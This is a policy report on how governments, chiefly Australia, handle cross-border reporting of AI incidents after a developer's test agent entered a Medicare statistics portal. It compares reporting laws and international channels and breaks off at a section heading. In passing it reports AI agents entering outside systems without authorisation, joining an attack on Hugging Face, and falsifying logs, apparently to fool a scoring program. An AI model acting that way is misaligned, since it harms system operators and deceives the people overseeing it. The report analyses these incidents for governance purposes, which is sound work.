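- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and use;
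- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the Australian government of incidents "rapidly";
- publish a safety and security framework and keep to it;
- adapt when standards and rules change.

The first duty matters for the Medicare case because it covers development. A law limited to released products would not have applied to an experimental model in a training run.

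Piper Alderman lists what the government has yet to settle, including what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties are and whether they apply to directors. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", a definition that a court could not easily apply. Legislators elsewhere define it by the amount of computing used in training. That test could exclude an older or smaller model that is still able to break into a poorly secured website.

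It is also unclear who would test the models. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments, while HeadTopics reports that the regulator would have that power. Piper Alderman interprets the plan to mean that the regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would supply the expertise. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about the specialists the plan depends on, "Where are those people in the plan?" His question has some merit because the institute's budget is small.

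The tests would have to examine how an agent reaches its goal. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, made this point in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Medicare agent's task was harmless, and a tester who checked only whether it returned the right figure for skin medicines would have found nothing wrong.

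The parliamentary committee on AI went into more detail in its final report, which Piper Alderman summarised on 2 December. The committee wants evaluators inside the companies to have "employee-like access", which is more than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI, where they had to ask for each dataset. It suggests that developers that train their models abroad meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, an American or British institute could end up evaluating the models on Australia's behalf. But those institutes usually need the developer's permission, so the Australian regulator would be relying on bodies that cannot compel developers to give access.

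The government's timetable has moved since September, when Charlton told the ABC that it meant to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. By November, Information Age was reporting that the government would announce further details by the end of the year and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. The committee's 46 recommendations, which include clear reporting deadlines, do not bind the government.

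### An offence without intent

A failure-to-prevent offence would punish the company for poor precautions, so prosecutors would not have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, in force since September 2024. A company is guilty if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew. The company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The maximum fine is at least 100,000 penalty units, or $33 million at the June 2026 rate, compared with $198,000 for a company convicted of unauthorised access.

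Under the review's suggested AI version, quoted in Information Age, a company would commit an offence if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor would argue about the test's design, such as why the agent had a live internet connection and whether anyone was watching the run. Company records can show this even when no employee foresaw what the agent would do.

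Legislators could not copy the bribery offence unchanged, because it depends on the associate having committed bribery, which requires intention. An AI model cannot commit a crime, so the new law would need its own definition of the harmful conduct, probably based on its effects. "Obtaining data that the operator had restricted" would cover the Medicare entry, but "causing damage" might not, since Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

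The law would also have to specify which company is responsible. In Irregular's tests, American developers supplied the models and an Israeli company built the environment with the open internet connection. The review's wording points to the developer, so the testing company would not be covered. Once a product is released, customers set its tasks, and the developer of a downloadable model may not know that anyone is running it.

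The burden of proof is just as important. In the bribery offence, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate. The review's wording makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it. Most of the evidence would be in California, and Australian police would again have to ask the US Justice Department for help. Putting the burden on the company would give it a reason to produce its own records, but criminal lawyers will object because the accused doesn't usually have to prove innocence.

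Courts would also need a standard for "reasonable" that doesn't rely on hindsight. In June 2026 no developer had publicly reported a test agent entering an outside organisation's systems, so OpenAI could argue that nobody expected it. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI now gives its models stored copies of web pages and could have done the same in June. After the Hugging Face disclosure in July, a developer would find it very hard to argue that nobody expected such an incident.

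The other criminal proposal, penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", may be easier to use because people who hide an incident do so knowingly. If a reporting duty had existed in August, OpenAI's staff would have known that the agent had entered the portal and that the company had not told Australia. Prosecutors could have proved this with emails, without needing a theory of the state of mind behind an agent's actions.

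The Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that, for the June entry itself, there was "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage".

### Reporting duties already in law elsewhere

The European Union, California and New York wrote their reporting rules before the incidents of 2026. The table compares them with the Australian plan.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
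|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed its safety chapter | The same | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
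| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
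| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI companies" | The Australian government | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" |

The figure 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of that amount. A separate article of the EU Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities, but a general research agent is not a high-risk system.

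Signing the voluntary code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send a first report by the deadline, update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the records for at least five years, but nothing comparable protects the log of the Medicare run. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

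California's law covers unreleased models. A report must include whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks of that use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature first passed a broader rule in June 2025. It required developers to report a model that acted by itself in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law.

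### The Medicare entry under each rule

OpenAI's security team had recorded the entry by 12 August, and the company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. None of the Californian, New York or European rules clearly covered the entry. If they had, their deadlines would have fallen between 15 and 27 August, at least two weeks before the company wrote.

The closest category in California's law is harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk can arise from a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Reading files on a statistics portal falls far short of that, so OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report in its home state. If it had, the report would have been due by 27 August.

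The Hugging Face attack may come closer, because California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents falsified some of their logs, but the outside investigators thought they were trying to fool the scoring program. A prosecutor would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's law would probably lead to the same result once it takes effect. If the Medicare entry did qualify, the 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's record, would fall on 15 August. The abandoned 2025 wording would have fit the case better because the agent acted in ways nobody had asked for. But the state would still have had to link a minor intrusion to an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

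The European answer is less certain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Medicare entry had none of these results. It fits better under the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks and would have required a report by 17 August. OpenAI could reply that the code only sets deadlines for incidents the Act already covers, and that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the code also calls for signatories to manage risks over a model's whole life, and a cautious company might have reported the entry anyway.

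Only the Australian review names the kind of event that happened. Its terms "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents" describe conduct, so a developer would not have to wait for harm before reporting. Under a 72-hour deadline, like the one Australian businesses already have for reporting ransom payments, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

A conduct-based trigger could also cover failed attempts, such as those at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which fell below OpenAI's disclosure thresholds. The review places near misses in its recommendation on protecting people who report, so the government may mean to encourage such reports without requiring them.

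The planned duty to keep security controls in place during development could help developers discover an entry sooner if the regulator reads the duty as requiring alarms during a run, whereas a reporting deadline would not. The committee also recommends "active risk monitoring". Requiring alarms looks feasible, since new alarms enabled OpenAI to warn New South Wales within 48 hours in a later case.

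### Passing a report to another government

Even if OpenAI had reported the entry in Brussels or Sacramento, Australia might not have heard about it.

The EU Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with Australia covering AI incidents is publicly known. The AI Office could have urged OpenAI to write to the Australian government, or told Australian officials in general terms to contact the company.

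California's law lets the state send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, so Australia couldn't use that law to request a copy. The most likely path would run from California to a federal agency, and from there to ASD through the Five Eyes partnership. Any office along the way could decide that an incident involving a statistics portal wasn't important enough to pass on. New York's law does not appear to provide for sharing reports with foreign governments.

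Australia could do better in its own bill. Its regulator will also learn of incidents that mainly concern other countries. For example, a company reporting a fault in an AI agent might mention that the agent had entered systems in Canada. Unless the bill makes an exception, secrecy rules could stop the regulator from telling the Canadian government. The March memorandum with Canada would not solve this, because it is subject to each country's law. Parliament could authorise the regulator to warn the cybersecurity agency of any affected country.

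Since 2024, Australian law has limited how the government may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. In October the committee proposed extending these limits to AI developers, and its final report also covered mandatory reports. Under the proposal, regulators could not use a report to impose a penalty, though they could investigate independently. The rule would not bind a prosecutor in California, so developers might say as little as possible unless Australia shares reports only on the written condition that recipients use them to protect systems.

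Some protection for companies that report incidents is probably worthwhile. Australian companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the law can require a report however damaging it is. But a company that fears punishment for what it reports will have its lawyers write the report, and OpenAI's email in September was already vague. The protection should not cover late reports. HeadTopics reports that the government expects to protect companies that report in time.

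A law could also require the developer to notify the affected operator directly, wherever it is. HeadTopics describes the planned Australian duty as one to inform "affected parties", while Piper Alderman describes a duty to notify the Australian government. If developers had to notify only the government, a Canadian hospital would depend on Australian officials to pass on the warning. OpenAI says it has already contacted more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, so direct notice is practical.

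### Making reports comparable

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework sets out what goes into an incident report. OECD staff collected 88 possible questions from existing schemes, including a public database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal on product recalls, and reduced them to 29 criteria. These cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and its task.

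California asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved. If Australia, Canada and the EU all collected the seven mandatory items, officials could see that three reports concerned the same model, or avoid counting the same incident twice. Under the framework, each government decides who must report, when, and who may read the reports. Because the framework focuses on harm, an agency looking for traces of an AI agent on its own servers would need further details, such as exact times and network addresses.

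### Objections to a reporting duty

Over-reporting is the most practical worry. Agents often misbehave in small ways, and a rule about "misaligned behaviour" could cover every attempt to open a page that an agent should not have opened. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly drafted rule could require 700 separate reports of it. Officials who receive thousands of trivial notices may miss the important one, much as Services Australia overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half.

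The law could be drafted to require one prompt report for each outside system that an agent enters, and a regular summary of failed attempts, similar to the summaries large developers send to California. The Australian Signals Directorate already handles more than 80,000 reports of cybercrime a year. A few hundred more from a handful of AI companies would be a small addition, although the staff who read them would need to understand agent logs.

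Security specialists may worry more about reports of weaknesses that nobody has repaired. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. A leaked report could do damage the same day. Withholding a report could also do damage, because the operator can't repair a weakness it hasn't heard about, and other people's agents may find it. In October, officials took several Australian government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a common programming language. Until a repair was complete, the developer could give the technical details to the operator alone and tell the regulator only the time, the system and the effects. The law would also need to exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests until then.

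International law gives Australia a reasonable basis for regulating the tests in California, because they had effects on its territory, though foreign companies might object. The EU already applies its AI Act to American developers that sell in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty, and they have some commercial reason to, because it would bind competitors who might otherwise not report incidents.

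The harder cases involve companies and people that don't operate in Australia. A testing firm such as Irregular, a foreign start-up with no Australian customers or someone running a downloaded model could send an agent into an Australian server without coming under the planned law. Australia would also have trouble collecting a fine from them abroad. In those cases, the most useful reporting duty would be a law in the home country that requires reports of unauthorised entry and lets the regulator tell the affected country. California's law lacks both provisions.

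## New channels between governments, September to November 2026

While Australia prepared its own duty to report, governments looked for ways to warn each other. Between 18 September and 9 November 2026, they held a closed meeting, published three joint statements and announced a channel between the United States and China, and a Canadian minister proposed a hotline. None of these steps appears to create legal obligations.

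| Step | Who took part | What they would share | Channel and speed | Evidence, liability, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' meeting, 18 September | Canada and "like-minded" ministers | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Reports of serious safety incidents | No channel, no deadline | Only a wish for an institution that could "enable verification" |
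| "Red phone", 25 September | Canada's AI minister, as a proposal | Not specified | A crisis line | Nothing |
| US–China channel, 25 September | The two governments | AI incidents | Not published | Nothing known |
| UK–Canada renewal, October | The two governments | Information on AI security, including sensitive reports | Five Eyes channels, no deadline | Nothing |
| Paris call, 9 November | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups | Early warnings and notices of serious incidents | Mechanism still to be studied, no timetable | A promise to clarify liability for large-scale damage |

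### Canada's meeting and the Call for Control

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, convened the meeting on 18 September. No participant list or text appears to be public. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) probably describes the same meeting. It reports that Solomon met his foreign counterparts after Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

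The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agree on standards, put them into their own national rules and check each other's progress, but the board can't give orders to a government or a bank. A similar board for AI could agree on when a developer must warn a foreign government, and each member would then put that rule into its own law. Nobody has published a design. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

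Three days after the meeting, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control at the United Nations in New York. In the official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

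The leaders mentioned incidents only once, in saying that governments and regional organisations should strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". That could mean a single system that all of them can read, or each of them passing on the reports it receives. The leaders did not define "serious" or propose a deadline. The Call is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

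Albanese and Carney both signed. Albanese's office had learned of the Medicare entry two days earlier, and he announced the entry later that week. The leaders wrote of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but they probably meant the summer's other cases, which were already public. Australia and Canada could also have started shared reporting between themselves under a memorandum in place since March.

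Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders are wasting time. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforce EU legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

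He is right about the time. His remedy is more plausible in Europe, where the Commission has been able to fine AI developers since August, than for the Medicare entry. Neither Australian nor American computer-crime law fits an entry that nobody is known to have intended, so jailing executives would require a different law.

On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that countries needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for rapid reporting, and for secure channels linking governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had waited 29 days to report the Medicare entry, which it could have reported by itself in August. Altman's proposal still improves on most of the governments'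 texts by including the operators, who have to fix the vulnerability.

### The red phone and the US–China channel

Solomon made his proposal at an event in Toronto on 25 September. "We need kind of like a red phone," he said, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on ‘pragmatic’ approach to AI regulation, minister says*, referring to the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow. He said G7 and G20 governments were talking. He did not say who would answer the phone or what they would have to report, or discuss the Australian case specifically.

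The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the original hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they added a rule about when to use it. Each promised to tell the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

An AI hotline would need a similar rule. It would also need a way for each government to find out what its companies' agents had done, whereas a nuclear power generally knows where its own warheads are. Nothing public suggests that the American government knew about the Medicare entry before September, so a hotline between Washington and Canberra would have gone unused until OpenAI disclosed the entry. After that, a request to preserve the agent log could have gone through the Budapest Convention's existing round-the-clock contacts.

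On the day Solomon spoke, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. On 20 September, senior officials of the two countries had pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed on a regular dialogue about AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither side appears to have published a text that defines an incident, names the offices on each side or sets a time limit.

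The channel makes most sense as a way to prevent misunderstandings. If an American developer's agent entered a Chinese government network during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack and respond as if it were one. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong, with some supporting detail, could prevent that. This would not require either government to hand over agent logs or pay for repairs, and each seems very unlikely to give the other's investigators access to its developers. The channel would not directly help a third country whose systems an American or Chinese agent had entered.

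### Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes

Of these texts, the UK–Canada partnership renewed in October comes closest to a working channel for confidential warnings. The original partnership, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced in May 2024, covered cooperation between AI safety institutes. In the renewal, the two governments also connect it to their national security partnership.

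The joint statement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), sets three priorities. Britain and Canada will work on AI security standards compatible enough for each country to recognise the other's practices. They will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of advanced models and on evaluation methods, and will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will also improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

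The last phrase is new, and it is vague. In intelligence work, "reporting" usually means the reports that agencies write and send to each other, so the two governments probably meant classified threat assessments, though they could also share a developer's confidential notice this way. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice to officials. The statement sets no deadlines, names no contact points or signatories, and does not list events that each side must report. It also does not cover evidence, liability or enforcement.

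The Australia–Canada memorandum is much more restrictive than the October statement, because its clause 5.1 excludes classified information and only the two industry departments are parties. The statement commits the British and Canadian governments as a whole, so it can cover their intelligence agencies.

In practice the difference is smaller than it looks. The Five Eyes channels grew out of intelligence cooperation in the Second World War, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can already use them to warn its Canadian counterpart. The October statement in effect gives officials who work on AI permission to take sensitive matters to the intelligence side, and gives the intelligence side a reason to expect them.

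In the Medicare case, ASD learned of the entry four days before Australia's AI Safety Institute did, so a warning to Canada through the Five Eyes could have gone out four days earlier than one from the institute. It could also have described the portal's weakness in detail before repairs were finished, which officials would hesitate to do in an ordinary email.

But a classified warning is harder to use. An agency that receives intelligence from a partner normally needs the partner's consent to pass it on, and the person who most needs the warning may be a systems administrator at a provincial hospital with no security clearance. Agencies deal with this by writing an unclassified version, which takes time. The traces that an AI agent leaves on a server seldom need secrecy, so it would be faster to send them openly and use the classified channel only for details of weaknesses that haven't been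 fixed.

Intelligence is also hard to use as evidence at trial, because the agency that supplied it rarely wants a court to examine how it was obtained. A Canadian prosecutor who had read a British report on an intrusion would still have to get the developer's records under a treaty.

The Five Eyes also leave out most of the countries that cooperate on testing AI. Only Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States belong to both the Five Eyes and the ten-member network of AI safety institutes. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union would need some other arrangement, such as the General Security of Information Agreement between Canada and France, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced in June. Such agreements set out how each side must protect the other's classified material, but they do not oblige either side to send any.

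The Five Eyes channels include the American government, which could be very helpful when the developer is American, because US agencies can phone the company or alert the FBI. In June 2026, the month of the Medicare entry, the partners jointly urged organisations to defend themselves against the fast-changing cyber risks from AI. Nobody has published an agreement among the five on what to do when one partner's developer is the source of the intrusion.

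### Who signed the Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Press reports differ on who signed it. Global News lists Japan among the governments that endorsed the call, while BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, names six governments and leaves Japan out.

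The shorter list is almost certainly right. It matches the one that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office issued, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces in full:

- governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
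- civil society: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The confusion probably comes from who attended. Leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone also took part, according to the French presidency's communiqué, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of the three is on the Canadian list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges and stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). It seems unlikely that she would have stressed this on the day Japan signed a common framework. The call is open to new signatories, so the list may have grown since.

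Australia appears on neither list, but it announced its own plan for a reporting duty the next day. The list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted, although the EU has the most detailed reporting rules in force. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July.

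### What the signatories promised in Paris

The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration of its kind to contain commitments from companies. The developers promise to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and have ways of shutting the models down. The signatories want a common evaluation framework that uses the work of the network of AI safety institutes, and a public collection of non-sensitive test results.

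The governments commit to strengthening early warning and notification of serious events, including cybersecurity incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation, and they plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Such channels might have helped the OpenAI employees who spoke to Fortune about the German wiki case.

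Unlike most of these texts, the Paris call also addresses liability. ABC Color reports that the policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, to protect those affected and give companies legal certainty. This is only a promise to act on the law. The Medicare entry would fall outside it, because having to repair one statistics portal is not large-scale damage.

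The early-warning promise would cover an entry like the Medicare one only if it counted as "serious". OpenAI signed, but under its own unpublished thresholds it had not at first reported the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews reports, so a signatory could wait another 29 days to finish an investigation without clearly breaking the promise.

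### The United States outside the call

On 20 September, Carney urged the United States, China and France to work with Canada on regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. Of those three, only France signed the Paris call. Karadeglija reports that Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still joined the Paris talks.

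The United States belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and to the Five Eyes. It has legal assistance treaties with Australia and Canada, a contact point under the Budapest Convention and, since September, the channel with China. The current administration seems to accept technical work and arrangements with partners it chooses, but to refuse an international body that might set rules for American companies.

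The United States' absence from the Paris call probably matters little for warnings, because the developer usually knows first, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face all signed for themselves. OpenAI, for example, can warn Ottawa without going through Washington. The absence of Google and Meta is a bigger gap. BetaKit notes that neither has signed, and models from both companies entered outside organisations' systems during tests by the Israeli firm Irregular. Neither company, nor the US government, has promised under the call to warn an affected country.

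For evidence and penalties, a developer's home country matters far more than its goodwill, because only American courts can compel a developer in the United States to produce its logs. The call is not binding, so an American signature would not have changed that by itself. It would have become valuable later, if the signatories do set up a cooperation mechanism. Without the United States, that mechanism could not get records from an unwilling company, though it could collect warnings from willing ones.

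### Whether a voluntary statement is worth having

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris call but expected it to fail. "If there is no teeth," he said, and no regulators to follow up, "it will never work". He said anyone who wanted to know how well voluntary standards worked should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge. In 2025, OpenAI had judged that the account of the person who later carried out the attack there did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Under the Paris call, companies would make similar judgments about AI incidents.

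The signatories presented the existing efforts of governments, researchers and companies as a basis for concrete cooperation. The best evidence for this view is the history of safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage the worst risks of their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish such frameworks, though they faced no penalty if they didn't. By 2026, California required large developers to publish one. Lawmakers found this easier because they could point to existing frameworks, and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

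The best counterevidence is the Medicare case, in which none of Australia's agreements visibly played a part. Contacts between officials are useful only if someone remembers to use them, including at weekends.

Voluntary arrangements could probably do better on that point without a new law. One government could send another a mock notice on a Saturday, worded as vaguely as OpenAI's email, and time how long it takes to reach the cybersecurity agency. The drill would show within a week whether the channel works, and would give lawmakers a realistic deadline to write into a statute. None of the autumn texts is known to provide for such a drill.

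But Martin-Bariteau is right that practice can't make a company hand over a log it refuses to share. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, made a milder complaint after the UN meetings. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow.

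### What remained for 2027

Britain plans to take the matter further in the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of the agenda and offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute. The G20 includes the United States and China, so any G20 text on incidents would either be weaker than the Paris call or need the support of governments that stayed out of it.

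No new arrangement between Australia and Canada was publicly known by early December 2026. The two governments could use the British wording in a separate arrangement under their memorandum. A single page naming ASD and its Canadian counterpart as the route for sensitive warnings would match the UK–Canada statement.

Canada now has its own reason to settle this in advance. Shortly before the Paris meeting, Carney announced that the federal government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, the Toronto developer. If a Cohere agent under test entered an Australian portal, Australia would have to request the records from a government that was also an investor in the company.

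## How countries investigate together in privacy, aviation and nuclear safety

Privacy regulators, air accident investigators and nuclear safety authorities have had to deal with harm that starts in one country and reaches another. They had to settle who warns whom, who leads the investigation, who sees the records and who pays. The Medicare entry raised the same questions, and some of their answers fit it better than others.

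### Clearview AI: one investigation, several outcomes

Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion images of faces from websites and offered police forces a tool that matched a photograph against them. In July 2020 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a joint investigation. The two regulators gathered the evidence together, and each then decided the case under its own law (OAIC, 2021).

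The two regulators relied on their national privacy laws, an enforcement arrangement within the Global Privacy Assembly (an international association of privacy regulators), and a memorandum of understanding announced four months before the investigation began (OAIC, 2020). The first clause of OAIC's *Memorandum of Understanding* "establishes a framework for cooperation", much like the first clause of the Australia–Canada memorandum on AI safety. But the privacy regulators enforce the law and have statutory powers to demand documents, which the two industry departments that signed the AI safety memorandum lack.

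In October 2021 the Australian commissioner found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and, according to OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021), by unfair means. She ordered the company to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to delete those it had. She could not fine Clearview, because the OAIC has to ask a court for a civil penalty. The British commissioner had the power to issue fines himself, and in May 2022 he fined Clearview £7.5 million, less than half the £17 million he had provisionally announced.

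Neither regulator has got much further. Clearview told the Australian regulator that it did no business in Australia, according to Information Age's *Govt drops further action against Clearview AI*. It also challenged the order in a tribunal, which ruled in May 2023 that the company had breached the privacy principles. OAIC's *Our international work* lists this ruling as a win. Clearview withdrew its challenge before the tribunal could decide what the company had to do about the breaches. OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) confirms that the original order still stands and that the regulator will take no further action for now.

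Carly Kind, the Australian commissioner, gave a practical reason for not pursuing Clearview AI further. *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* (How) quotes her telling a Senate hearing that the company was not "present here in the jurisdiction" and that checking its compliance was a technical matter. Its founder had said it was impossible to tell whether an Australian appeared in its images. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to keep its agents out of Australian systems would have the same trouble checking compliance, because it could not see the agent logs.

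In Britain, Clearview appealed, and a tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's activities fell outside the kinds of processing that the law covered, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Two years later a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) presents that as proof that it can act against companies anywhere in the world. In December 2025, more than five years after the investigation opened, the higher tribunal let Clearview take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal.

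### The Canadian orders

Canada investigated Clearview AI separately. The federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta each opened a case in February 2020, then combined them to avoid duplicating their own work and Clearview's. Their report, *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021), concludes that the company carried out mass surveillance without consent. Clearview had opened 48 accounts for Canadian police forces and other organisations, but only the national police force, the RCMP, became a paying customer.

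Clearview left the Canadian market during the investigation but refused to delete the images. The federal commissioner had no power to order their deletion, so the three provinces ordered it in December 2021. In *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites the case in asking parliament for stronger federal powers.

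Clearview has mostly lost in the Canadian courts. According to Miller Thomson's *Recent decision marks a new era for Alberta’s privacy laws*, an Alberta judge upheld that province's order in May 2025 but found parts of its privacy law unconstitutional. On 18 February 2026, British Columbia's highest court upheld that province's order. According to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026), the judges held that the location of servers and users matters less than it once did, and that Clearview's business depended on access to every jurisdiction, including British Columbia. In Quebec, a court had sealed some documents in March 2025 but had not ruled on that province's order when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* appeared.

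The British Columbia ruling would help a Canadian regulator claim authority over a foreign developer whose agent entered a Canadian server. An agent that picks its own targets across the internet resembles Clearview's image collector in the way that mattered to the judges, because its operator does not keep it out of any particular country. The ruling does not require an American court to enforce the order.

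### 23andMe: what regulators could not see

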